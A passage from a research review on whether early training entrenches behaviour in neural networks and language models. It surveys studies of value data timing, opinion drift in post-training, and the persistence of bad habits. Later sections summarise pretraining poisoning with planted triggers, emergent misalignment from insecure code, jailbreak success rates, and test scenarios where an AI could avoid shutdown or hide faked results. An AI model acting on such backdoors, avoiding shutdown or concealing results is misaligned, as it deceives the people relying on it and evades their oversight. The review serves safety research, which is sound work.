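Later learning can also depend on early learning even if no particular feature stays fixed. In *Early Learning Shapes Later Directions Of Representation Change In Continual Learning*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) took pretrained image networks and trained them on a series of new classification tasks. They identified the 8 to 24 main directions in which the networks' representations of a fixed set of images moved during the second task. In all eight combinations of network and dataset, the representations later moved more along these directions than along comparable random ones.

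To test whether the early task was responsible, researchers made pairs of networks that differed only in their second task, then trained both networks in each pair on identical data. On average, each network's later changes favoured the directions set by its own second task.

Next, they penalised movement in the favoured directions while the networks learned a new task. Average accuracy over the first five epochs was 6.5 to 21.6 percentage points lower than with a penalty that removed a similar amount of movement in random directions. When both penalties had the same strength, the difference was only 0.4 to 8.3 points and was clear in five of the eight combinations.

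This is direct evidence that later learning uses something that earlier learning set up. However, the representations can change substantially while they keep moving in the same directions. All of these networks had already been extensively pretrained, so the study doesn't show what happens in the first stage of learning from random weights.

### When early data take up the room

The capacity explanation is mainly about harm to later learning. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, compare two networks of the same size. One trains on the target data from the start, while the other begins with different data. Both then go through the same second phase, which consists mostly of target data. Their measure, called primacy sensitivity, is the difference in performance that remains after unlimited training:

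Δ(N) = lim (t→∞) [ ℓ_other-first(t) − ℓ_target-first(t) ]

N is the number of parameters, t is the number of updates, and ℓ is the error or loss on the target data. A positive value means the other data did lasting harm. In practice, Harwani and Zheng train until performance on the target data levels off.

They measured primacy sensitivity in networks with two hidden layers, using pictures of digits, clothes and Japanese characters. The harmful early data were real pictures with random labels, which a network can fit only by memorising them. After 30,000 updates on these pictures, the networks trained for another 120,000 at the same learning rate. Three quarters of the later updates used correctly labelled pictures, and the rest used a new randomly labelled set.

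Narrow networks that began with random labels ended up much less accurate than equally narrow ones that began with correct labels. The accuracy of the second group shows that narrow networks had enough units to learn the task. The gap in accuracy shrank sharply as width increased and almost disappeared in the widest networks. The narrow networks remained less accurate even though networks of every width had largely forgotten the random labels they learned first.

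The permuted labels in the blur paper were harmless, but a network can correct for permuted labels in its last layer. Memorising a separate random label for each picture also changes the layers below.

### Do the networks reuse the same units?

Harwani and Zheng suggest that small networks have to learn the target data with units they already use for the early data, while large networks can use other units. To test this, they listed the units most active on the early data at the end of the first phase and those most active on the target data at the end of training. Their overlap score is the number of units on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If each list has ten units and five are on both, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.

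The overlap generally fell as width increased, along with primacy sensitivity. Chance alone wouldn't produce this fall, because each list contains a fixed share of the units. If two random lists each contain 10 percent of the units, their expected overlap score is about 0.05 at any large width. But when the lists included only the most active units, the overlap rose again in larger networks. The evidence is also correlational. One could test the explanation by resetting the units that the early data recruited and comparing the effect with that of resetting an equal number of other units.

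A shortage of units also doesn't explain why early data should have more influence than later data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a simplified linear model, the best network with room for N features keeps the N most useful ones, where a feature's usefulness is its strength multiplied by the frequency of its task.

Suppose a network has room for one feature. An early feature has strength 1 but now appears in only a quarter of updates, while a later one has strength 0.5 and appears in the other three quarters. Usefulness, measured as strength times frequency, is 0.25 for the early feature and 0.375 for the later one, so the network should switch to the later feature even though it learned the early one first.

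Huang and colleagues found the same kind of competition in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Larger models learned rarer tasks and forgot less about a task between its appearances in the data. This supports the claim that small models run short of capacity, but the study compared frequent and rare data, not early and late data. For units to remain used for early data when later data is more useful, something must also make them hard to reuse. Harwani and Zheng suggest a loss of plasticity but do not settle on a mechanism.

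Language models with little spare capacity often forget earlier learning when they are trained on something new. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. They cite estimates that language models store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so this one would hold at most 3 megabytes. During fine-tuning on Spanish, it could improve only by getting worse at English. Larger models with the same pretraining loss forgot less. Small or heavily trained models failed to reach the target level of Spanish only when a strong penalty discouraged changes to their old predictions. Constantinescu and colleagues similarly found that EWC created a critical period.

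### The evidence from larger language models

Harwani and Zheng also trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters. For the first half of training, they trained each model on either English or another kind of text (code, mathematics, German or Finnish). In the second half, three quarters of the updates used English and the rest used the other text. At every size, models that began with other text ended up worse at predicting English than models that began with English.

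The order of the data isn't the only possible cause. English made up 87.5 percent of all updates for the English-first models, but only 37.5 percent for the others. Harwani and Zheng consider each phase largely sufficient for convergence, yet the total amount of text was small for models of this size:

| Parameters | Updates | Text processed | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 18,000 | 0.29 billion bytes | 2.9 |
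| 500 million | 54,000 | 0.88 billion bytes | 1.8 |
| 1 billion | 86,000 | 1.41 billion bytes | 1.4 |

Marek and colleagues estimate that training uses computing power most efficiently at 7 to 20 tokens per parameter, and a token usually covers several bytes. By that standard, these models had much unused capacity. Their higher English loss may be due more to too little training on English than to a shortage of units. Because the amount of data grew with model size, the experiment can't show whether size alone reduces primacy sensitivity.

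Their remedy, Exposure Therapy, mixes in some of the later data from the start. Each update has a 30 percent chance of using a batch from a fixed tenth of the English data instead of the scheduled text. This reduced the harm to English in every test on the billion-parameter models. It also lowered the average loss over both kinds of text. However, it raised English's share of all updates from 37.5 to about 56 percent. A fairer comparison would give another group of models the same extra English only in the second half.

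In a variant with 100-million-parameter models, English came first and was absent from the second half of training. Exposure Therapy made little difference to how well these models learned code and mathematics, though it still helped with German and Finnish. The benefit for later learning therefore seems to depend partly on how different the two kinds of text are, and on whether later training keeps rewarding performance on the early material.

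Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, controlled the amount of data more carefully. They trained language models for exactly one pass over a music dataset, and varied how much of it came during pretraining and how much in a later stage devoted to music. Moving more of the music into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after the later stage. But after further training on chemistry, models with some music in pretraining had kept more of their musical ability than models with none.

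In their explanation, early learning survives because later training doesn't use it, which is almost the reverse of later learning depending on it. In a two-layer linear network, early exposure to the music data creates features that only those data activate. Chemistry data produce no gradient for these features, so training on chemistry leaves them unchanged. Without early exposure, the network has to adapt features that other tasks also use, and training on chemistry then overwrites them.

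*The Finetuner's Fallacy* also found gains from early exposure to specialist data. On mathematical proofs, a 1-billion-parameter model trained on such data throughout pretraining outperformed a 3-billion-parameter model trained on it only during fine-tuning. So a change in training can sometimes substitute for size, as Harwani and Zheng argue. But the smaller model was also trained on the specialist data many more times, and the paper attributes the gain to less overfitting rather than to freed capacity.

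### Telling dependence and capacity apart

Dependence and capacity could both be real, because they explain different outcomes. The speech recognisers kept a trace of German without any lasting loss in French. The narrow image networks lost their early behaviour but remained worse at the later task. The two explanations also predict different responses to changes in the network:

| Change | If dependence is the cause | If capacity is the cause |
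|---|---|---|
| More later computations use an early feature | It changes less | No direct effect |
| More layers are built on the early feature | It changes less | No direct effect |
| The network is wider from the start | Little effect if later learning still uses the feature | Less harm to later learning |
| Fresh units become available when the data change | Little effect if later learning still uses the feature | Less harm to later learning |

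The existing experiments don't test these differences well. Plantinga and colleagues used only one network size. Harwani and Zheng varied width but kept all their language models seven layers deep. Blur does more damage in deeper networks, which is consistent with later learning being built on early learning, but also with competition between features.

Repeating the speech experiment at several widths, with the same depth and data, would help but might not settle the question. Extra width could ease a shortage of units, but it could also let the recogniser build new sound features beside the old ones, so that French would depend less on the features learned from German.

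A cleaner test would keep the network's size fixed and vary how many later tasks use the same early feature. Researchers could first train that feature to the same strength in every network, then add one, ten or a hundred tasks that rely on it. While continuing to train on those tasks, they would introduce data that require a different feature. If early features persist because later learning depends on them, the original feature should change less as the number of added tasks grows. A control group of networks would learn the same number of tasks that rely on other features, to check that the effect doesn't come from the added tasks using up units.

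## Do values and behaviour learned early persist in language models?

Values that a language model learns in pretraining can survive ordinary post-training, but it is less clear that learning them early in pretraining makes much difference. In the best-controlled comparison, models trained on statements of values from the start of pretraining later made better choices in moral dilemmas than models trained on the same statements only at the end. Two other studies found that a later start worked nearly as well or better. Most of this research varies the timing of good data. The few experiments that train in a bad behaviour and then try to remove it are small or indirect.

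### The same reflections, early or late

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) started from a constitution, a written list of principles for an AI assistant. Another language model read the beginnings of ordinary pretraining documents and wrote short first-person comments on them in light of those principles. The researchers inserted these comments, called reflections, into about 10 percent of the documents. Harmful and harmless documents each made up half of the selected text. A special marker before each reflection identified the assistant as the speaker. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55 percent to the training text.

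The team pretrained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, in five versions:

- ordinary documents without reflections
- ordinary documents, but with no learning from the harmful ones
- reflections from the first token onwards
- reflections only in midtraining, which in this study was the stage when the learning rate falls
- reflections from the first token, and all of them again in midtraining

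The model with reflections from the start and the one with reflections only in midtraining were trained on exactly the same text. All five versions then went through the same post-training on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers expressed the constitution's values.

One test used questions with four possible answers, only one of which complied with the constitution. Models that had seen reflections from the start did best, especially on the harder questions. Another test used moral dilemmas that training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must either report them or hide them so that patients can keep taking it. Models that had seen reflections early prioritised truthfulness and justice most highly, while all the others favoured learning and creativity.

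The researchers ran the same comparison with smaller models and less text. The table gives the lead of the early-start model in percentage points:

| Measure | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risky choices than with reflections only in midtraining | about 4 | 19 |
| Fewer risky choices than with no reflections | about 2 | 18 |
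| More correct answers on hard constitution questions than with reflections only in midtraining | about 7 | 14 |

At the larger scale, the early-start model beat the model without reflections by 18 points and the midtraining model by 19. Adding reflections only in midtraining therefore did not reduce risky choices.

Minder and colleagues conclude that the advantage of an early start grows with the scale of pretraining. The trend is based on only two scales, which differed in both model size and amount of text. At the smaller scale, all versions behaved much alike in the dilemmas, so the 4-point lead could be chance. Still, the 19-point lead at the larger scale is a large gap between models that learned from the same text. Harwani and Zheng found the opposite trend, with early learning impairing larger networks less, but they measured how well the networks fitted new data, not which values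 the networks expressed.

Midtraining alone, however, did at least as well as an early start at making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests. Every version with reflections resisted them better than the versions without reflections.

The experiment's design could exaggerate the effect of timing. The midtraining model had already read the documents once, and when it saw them again with reflections added, it learned only from the reflections, whereas the early-start model learned from the documents and reflections together. In a separate test at the smaller scale, the team gave a model reflections from the start but blocked learning from the harmful documents around them. Its constitution score fell close to that of a model without reflections, so some of the midtraining model's disadvantage may come from learning the reflections separately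 from their documents.

### Early values need later training that fits them

Minder and colleagues repeated post-training with the same prompts but used the answers from the original datasets, which did not follow the constitution. The early-start model's advantage in the dilemmas appeared only after post-training on the matching answers. The researchers call this link between the speaker learned in pretraining and the later assistant *persona binding*. Constitution scores and resistance to jailbreaks depended on it much less.

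The researchers separated what the assistant had learned in pretraining from what it had learned later by removing every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. They then checked whether the finished assistant still cited that article where it was relevant. They did this for five articles. On average, the early-start model cited the missing article 21 percent as often as it did after the full post-training. A model without reflections never cited it. This is good evidence that material from pretraining can surface in an assistant even when no post-training example cites it, though citing a principle is easier than acting on it.

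The amount of safety training had little effect on values. The early-start models kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas as the share of safety conversations in post-training varied from 0 to 60 percent. More safety conversations mainly improved resistance to jailbreaks, and most of that gain came from the first 5 percent.

To see what later training would weaken, the team trained the finished assistants on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All of them became worse at following the constitution and made riskier choices, but the early-start models still did better than the others. Resistance to harmful requests fell sharply whether a model had started early or late. On one set of requests, the share of successful attacks rose from about 2 percent to between 20 and 60 percent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both values and resistance in every model.

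However, nobody tried to train the early values away. They survived training that neither encouraged nor discouraged them, just as the musical ability in the experiments of Feng and colleagues survived training on chemistry.

The internal basis for such dispositions does seem to form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four personas in two families of open models. Each persona corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity, and shifting the activity in that direction strengthens the persona. These directions appeared very early in pretraining, and directions taken from a pretrained model still worked on its fully post-trained versions. But each stage of post-training changed how the personas showed in the model's behaviour, so a disposition may change even if its direction persists.

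### Safety data that start partway through

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied the starting point more finely. The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start of pretraining, 20 percent of the way through, 60 percent of the way through, or not at all. Before any safety data was introduced, the models trained only on text that a filter had classified as safe. The safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. For one set of models, the researchers also marked harmful text with a special tag.

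They tested each model with two ways of generating text. In ordinary decoding, a program picks each next token at random from the ten most likely. Their safety-aware alternative, SafeBeam, keeps ten candidate continuations and drops the half that seem most likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. The best starting point depended on the method:

| Test | Best start, ordinary decoding | Best start, SafeBeam |
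|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After instruction tuning | 20 or 60 percent | 0 percent |
| After further fine-tuning on mathematics | about 20 percent | 0 percent |
| Under attack with specially optimised text | No clear difference | 20 or 60 percent |

Starting early also made it easier to distinguish harmful from harmless text using the model's internal activity, especially with the tag. This could explain why SafeBeam, which relies on the tag, mostly worked best with an early start. However, the clearer distinction did not make ordinary answers safer.

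If models kept whatever they learned first, introducing safety data at 0 percent of training should have produced the safest model in every comparison. That model's safety data also ran for the longest, all 600 billion tokens, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20 percent and 240 billion for a start at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this difference, and point out that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer.

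The study's design has one strength that the paper doesn't discuss. Every model that received safety data kept receiving it until the end of pretraining, so recency can't explain the differences between them. The models that started receiving it at 0 and 20 percent of pretraining differed only in their first 120 billion tokens. They then had the same kind of training for another 480 billion, yet with ordinary decoding the model that started later was often safer. If this is more than chance variation between training runs, the first fifth of pretraining had a lasting effect, and including safety data in it often made the model less safe.

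The delayed models trained only on safe text in their first phase, so the experiment compares two acceptable ways to start training. The model trained only on safe text from start to finish was the least safe pretrained model under ordinary decoding.

### Documents about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on how its pretraining text describes AI systems. They used other models to write millions of research papers, news articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of pretraining and 50 billion of midtraining, with these documents making up about 1 percent of the data.

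The test consisted of 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable and one misaligned action. The misaligned action was always tempting, for instance because it would help the AI avoid being shut down. For 2,671 questions, the synthetic documents described similar situations, with about 2,800 documents for each. The other 1,503 questions had no such documents.

Before post-training, an ordinary model chose the misaligned action in 45 percent of the questions with related documents, while a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose it in 9 percent. On the questions without related documents, the rates were 40 and 6 percent, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Post-training narrowed the gap but did not close it. When a prompt told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time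 and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI 9 percent.

The researchers then compared adding the documents throughout pretraining and midtraining, only in midtraining, and only in a short extra stage at the end. In the pretrained models, documents added later had larger effects, whether they described good or bad behaviour. After post-training, the model trained on good documents throughout chose misaligned actions 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model trained on them only at the end.

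The difference of two percentage points is small, given that the model with documents throughout was trained on about 5.5 billion tokens of them and the late models on 0.5 billion. The team had the resources for only one pretraining run per version, and their error ranges come from rewording the questions, so another run might erase or reverse the difference. The evidence is stronger for the practical conclusion that late documents bring most of the benefit than for any ranking of early and late.

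### Why the timing results are hard to compare

These three experiments differ in more than timing:

| Study | Special data in the model with the earliest start | Special data in the model with the latest start | Who still gets them at the end of pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | 2.7 billion tokens | The same 2.7 billion tokens | Both | Teaches the same values |
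| Tice and colleagues | 5.5 billion tokens | 0.5 billion tokens | Both | General, with safety examples mostly about misuse |
| Sam and colleagues | Present during 600 billion tokens of training | Present during 240 billion tokens | Both | General, with safety examples |

In every study, the models given the special data early kept receiving it until the end of pretraining. No study includes a model that gets the special data for the first fifth of pretraining and ordinary text after that. The experiments can show that starting late is too late for some purposes. But they have a serious gap, given the definition of entrenchment, because they don't test whether an early lesson lasts through the rest of pretraining without reinforcement.

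Late data also have the advantage of being recent. If all the reflections are in midtraining, the model trains on them in concentrated form just before post-training, which may help explain why midtraining worked so well against jailbreaks. The large advantage of early data in the dilemmas is more impressive because it appeared despite the recency of late data.

Differences in learning rate further complicate the comparison. Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again at the start of midtraining, while Minder and colleagues lowered it during midtraining. Late data therefore probably had more power to change the models in the Tice study. Nobody has repeated either experiment with the other's schedule, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement this explains.

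Finally, the benchmarks measure different dispositions, such as refusing harmful requests, choosing the honest option in a dilemma and continuing harmful sentences. Minder and colleagues got opposite answers about timing from two tests of the same models. They also inferred each model's choice from the probabilities it gave the options, because models of this size often hedge or refuse when they write freely. A preference measured this way may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

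### Values set by the first stage of post-training

Similar questions arise within post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, followed by preference training, where it learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages in *Value Drifts*. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

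Fine-tuning on two datasets that were not meant to teach opinions quickly shifted the opinions a language model expressed. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, made its answers more supportive instead. The results differed because 72.3 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

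Preference training on two popular datasets then made mostly small changes, and the general pattern from fine-tuning remained. One exception was climate change, where one method raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.27, more than Alpaca had shifted the model on immigration.

This looks like entrenchment until one examines the pairs. The chosen and rejected answers mostly took the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. If both answers in a pair are neutral about immigration, preferring one of them teaches the model nothing about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues therefore built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, and tried three methods of preference training:

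- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the chosen answers were supportive. When they were opposed, the model moved only part of the way.
- Simple preference optimisation (SimPO), which stops pushing once the chosen answer is ahead by a set margin, raised support by 0.15.
- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning, changed support by 0.02 or less in either direction.

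PPO includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, and the opinions changed more when the researchers weakened that penalty. It is designed to preserve earlier learning, like the penalty Constantinescu and colleagues used to create a critical period in language models. The opinions set by fine-tuning persisted partly because nothing contradicted them and partly because some methods limit how much further training can change them.

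Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tried to reverse political opinions they had trained into a language model. They fine-tuned copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans answer differently, varying the share of Democratic answers from 0 to 100 percent. The resulting models ranged from almost completely Republican to almost completely Democratic. They then trained each model further on a new mixture of answers.

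A second round of fine-tuning on roughly balanced data made the model even-handed, whatever its initial preference. DPO on balanced data left it close to its original opinion, and a model with an extreme opinion became neutral only if the new data clearly favoured the other side. In some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, no mixture of data made the model neutral.

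GRPO compares the rewards of several answers generated by the model. If the model gives the unpopular answer one time in a hundred and generates eight answers per question, about 92 percent of questions produce no example of it to reward. A behaviour can therefore persist even when the network is able to change, because the alternative rarely appears among the answers being compared.

### What remains after an opinion has been reversed

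Liu and colleagues also compared models that had reached similar opinions by different routes. They fine-tuned each model towards the party it currently opposed, then measured how often it switched sides on questions where it had agreed with its current party:

| First opinion | Final opinion | Switched, after two training stages | Switched, after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | Democratic | 26% | 28% |
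| Neutral | Democratic | 29% | 41% |
| Republican | Democratic | 37% | 83% |
| Republican | Republican | 20% | 25% |
| Neutral | Republican | 36% | 44% |
| Democratic | Republican | 35% | 62% |

After three stages, models that had once held an opinion returned to it much more readily than models that had started neutral adopted it. Similarly, the speech recognisers relearned German faster after appearing to lose it. The evidence after two stages is weak, because formerly Republican models switched back somewhat more often than initially neutral ones switched, but formerly Democratic models did not.

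The result was different when a prompt told two-stage models to give the opposing party's answer. Democratic models that had started neutral switched on 39 percent of questions, but those that had started Republican switched on only 2 percent. A strong first opinion made the opposite final opinion firmer. This may be because reversing a strong opinion takes more one-sided data, which would also strengthen the new opinion. All these figures come from one model and one political divide.

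### Bad behaviour first

In a direct counterpart of the blur experiment, researchers would teach a model a bad disposition in only the first part of pretraining, then train it on good data, put it through thorough post-training, and measure how much of the disposition remained. They would need one comparison model that never learned the disposition and another that learned it from the same data much later. No experiment of this kind seems to have been published for a language model of practical size.

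Tice and colleagues gave a model documents about badly behaved AI throughout pretraining. Its misaligned choices rose from 45 to 51 percent on questions related to the documents and did not rise on the others. After post-training, this model made fewer misaligned choices than one trained without the added documents. When similar documents were added late, however, the increase could persist after post-training. These results are evidence against early entrenchment, but the first model also saw the documents during midtraining, so the experiment did not test the effect of early data alone.

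*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) also found that bad data can help. Small models pretrained on data with 10 percent toxic text at first produced more toxic writing than models pretrained on clean text. After the researchers steered the internal activity of both groups away from toxicity, the models that had seen toxic text produced less toxic writing than the others. The benefit shrank when the share of toxic text rose above 10 percent. A model that has learned to represent a fault clearly may be easier to correct, which is another reason not to expect the effects of bad early training always to last.

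The closest match to the blur experiment comes from very small models. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer networks on short artificial descriptions of people. Five rules determined which descriptions were acceptable. One required anyone named Alice to be a builder. Pretraining lasted 800 epochs, followed by 200 epochs of fine-tuning on acceptable descriptions only. During pretraining, the share of rule-breaking descriptions fell from 80 to 5 percent for some networks and rose from 5 to 80 percent for others, so both groups saw the same number in total. For further groups, the share stayed constant.

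By the end of pretraining, the networks with a falling share broke the rules less than those with a rising share, as one would expect from their most recent data. Fine-tuning reversed the order. In sentences the networks wrote freely, rule-breaking almost vanished in every group. But prompts that set up a rule and asked for the word it required showed clear differences:

| Share of rule-breaking sentences in pretraining | Rule-breaking on targeted prompts after fine-tuning |
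|---|---|
| 80 percent throughout | High |
| Falling from 80 to 5 percent | About as high |
| Rising from 5 to 80 percent | Low |
| 5 percent throughout | About as low |

This is evidence that an early bad habit can outlast both a cleaner second half of pretraining and a fully clean correction. With 20 networks in each group, the result is unlikely to be an accident of one run. A test can easily miss what remains of the habit, since the networks' free writing showed almost no trace of it.

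How far this finding applies to larger models is uncertain. The networks trained repeatedly on the same 1,200 sentences, and the "habit" was five associations between words. Bruijns and colleagues also did not try longer fine-tuning or a higher learning rate. In Pawlak's blur experiments, a higher rate repaired most of the damage.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that learning a behaviour early does not always make it hard to suppress. Small networks learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, and most of the early data came from one of these tasks. The researchers could then train a network to refuse either task with little effect on the other. When both tasks had been equally common from the start, training a network to refuse one tended to make it refuse both.

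Studies that plant data in pretraining partly test whether early learning persists in ordinary language models. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that several bad behaviours planted in a small part of the pretraining data survived post-training, but a tendency to comply with harmful requests did not. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested a planted preference for one named entity over another. After fine-tuning, models with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent. The effect therefore persisted less in larger models, whereas the early lead that Minder and colleagues found grew with model size. The post-training used by Minder and colleagues reinforced the early values, which may explain the difference.

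*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) compared three points in pretraining and found that models learned a planted behaviour about equally fast at each. Further training on clean text weakened the behaviour only slowly. But the behaviour appeared only after a particular trigger, so ordinary text rarely trained the model against it.

Traces of early learning that survive later training also do not prove that early learning is unusually persistent. Fine-tuning a finished model on insecure computer code can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that further training on correct code reverses this. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Bad answers almost disappeared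 from the standard test, but they were ten times as common when the prompt resembled the original coding data, though still only 0.41 percent. The model had learned this behaviour after pretraining, yet some of it survived correction. Without a late-learning comparison, researchers running a reversal test could therefore mistake traces that learning at any stage might leave for an effect of early learning.

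## Which explanations predict entrenched behaviour?

Of the six general explanations, only competition and dependence predict that a network could keep one disposition while learning other things normally, and the evidence for competition is stronger. Researchers have also proposed causes that apply mainly to behaviour. Pretraining data may outweigh later data because there is so much more of it, or post-training may only select among characters the model learned in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, an early habit can also shape the data that should correct it. Each of these explanations has to account for how quickly fine-tuning often changes a model's behaviour.

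### What each mechanism implies for a disposition

A language model might learn early in training to flatter users by agreeing with them whether or not they are right, and its developers might later try to make it honest.

Achille and colleagues propose that a critical period ends when a network can no longer move Fisher information between its layers. Recovery from early training on blurred images required such a move, because the middle layers had to take over work from the top ones. Training a flattering model to be honest probably doesn't require this. If the model can already represent the difference between true and false claims, its upper layers mostly need to use that difference in another way. This account therefore predicts that dispositions stay easy to change.

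There is a little evidence that the relevant weights sit near the output. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took two chat models and found the direction in weight space from each one back to its pretrained version. They then checked which ordinary training examples push the weights in that direction. In the last layer, examples with large gradients did so more than examples with moderate gradients, but in the middle layers there was no difference. The correlations were modest (0.18 to 0.41), and the effect appeared in different parts of the last layer in the two models.

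Small effective steps scale down every change to a layer by the same factor. If they caused entrenchment, flattery would be no slower to change than any other behaviour with a gradient of the same size, and larger steps would speed up both. That makes it hard to explain the chemistry experiment of Minder and colleagues, in which the same models, in the same training run, lost much of their resistance to harmful requests but kept the advantage in values that came from an early start. Step size may determine how much a model changes overall, but something else has to determine which dispositions are lost first.

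Sharpness predicts fragility in behaviour too. Bach and colleagues use the idea of a "safety basin", a region of weight space where a model keeps refusing harmful requests and at whose edge refusals collapse abruptly. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 3,000 harmless instructions with the largest gradients, the share of successful attacks rose from 2.1 to 18.4 percent and the basin shrank by more than a third. With 3,000 examples of middling gradient, the share rose only to 5.8 percent. A steep edge helps explain how a model loses a good disposition that nobody trained against, but not why a bad disposition would last.

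If dormant or saturated units caused entrenched behaviour, the model should also learn everything else badly. The models in which earlier dispositions had a lasting effect don't show this general difficulty. For instance, the Llama model trained on political survey questions kept a trace of its first opinion but still learned new answers easily.

Competition makes a sharper prediction. When a user is right, a flattering answer and an honest one are the same, so such conversations can't teach a model to prefer honesty. Only conversations in which the user is wrong separate the two. Let f be the probability that the model flatters, written as a sigmoid of a single number z, and let q be the share of training examples in which flattery and honesty give different answers. Only these examples affect z, and each adds a loss of −log(1 − f). Gradient descent with small steps then gives

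dz/dt = −q · f

Starting from f = 0.98, the model takes about 5/q units of time to reach f = 0.5, where q is the fraction of examples that separate the two dispositions. That is 5 units if every example separates them and 500 if one in a hundred does. If none do, the flattery never fades at any learning rate, even in a network with no damaged units.

This explanation fits the planted behaviours that needed a rare trigger. It also fits the opinions that mostly survived preference training until Bhatia and colleagues used pairs of responses that disagreed. The hardest case for it is the habit that Bruijns and colleagues still found after 200 epochs of fine-tuning on acceptable sentences. But a sentence may count as acceptable just because it never mentions Alice, and the network learns nothing about her job from such a sentence.

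The dependence explanation predicts that flattery will last if other abilities have come to rely on it, and that removing it will damage those abilities. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) propose using such dependence beneficially, by rewriting pretraining text from the first token onwards as the experience of a single first-person narrator with consistent values. They expect this to make knowledge, skills and values much harder to separate.

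The nearest test so far only partly supports this expectation. Minder and colleagues found and removed the direction in their models' internal activity that controls refusal. Refusals broke down in every model, including those that had seen value-laden reflections from the start of training. General abilities did not suffer, so they evidently did not depend on refusing. The models that had seen reflections from the start also made worse choices in moral dilemmas than before, but they still chose better than the other models. It is unknown whether also removing the values behind those choices would make the models less capable.

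| Explanation | Prediction for a disposition such as flattery | Comparison with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher information moving between layers | Stays easy to change | Fits quick fine-tuning, but not the habits that last |
| Small effective steps | Changes slowly, like everything else, and yields to larger steps | Does not explain why values outlasted refusals in the same training |
| Sharpness | Easily damaged, even by unrelated training | Fits the loss of refusals, but gives no reason for persistence |
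| Dormant or saturated units | Persists only in models that learn everything badly | Models with lasting traces still learned other things |
| Competition | Lasts while later data fit it as well as the alternative, and yields to data that separate them | Best supported, mostly by results from fine-tuning |
| Dependence | Lasts if other abilities rely on it, and removing it harms them | Fails for refusals and remains open for values |

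### The pull of the larger dataset

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a different reason for behaviour to drift back. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that they are hard to move away from their pretrained behaviour through alignment (the training that makes a model helpful and safe) and move back towards it when fine-tuned further.

The argument treats a language model as a compression program. A text to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so learning to predict text well is the same as learning to compress it. Ji and colleagues consider one model of limited size that compresses three datasets together: a huge one for pretraining, a small one for alignment, and an even smaller one that disturbs the balance. Each dataset counts in proportion to its size, so the pretraining data dominate the compromise.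 If the pretraining set is k times as large as the alignment set, they prove that, up to a constant factor,

change in compression of alignment data = k × change in compression of pretraining data

With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining data and 1 billion tokens of alignment data, the ratio k between them is 10,000. The paper compares this imbalance to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

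The proof assumes that the data follow a particular heavy-tailed distribution, and Ji and colleagues name this as its main theoretical weakness. A more basic limit for explaining early learning is that the proof pools the three datasets without any order. The result therefore depends on how much data the model saw, and it would be the same if pretraining came second.

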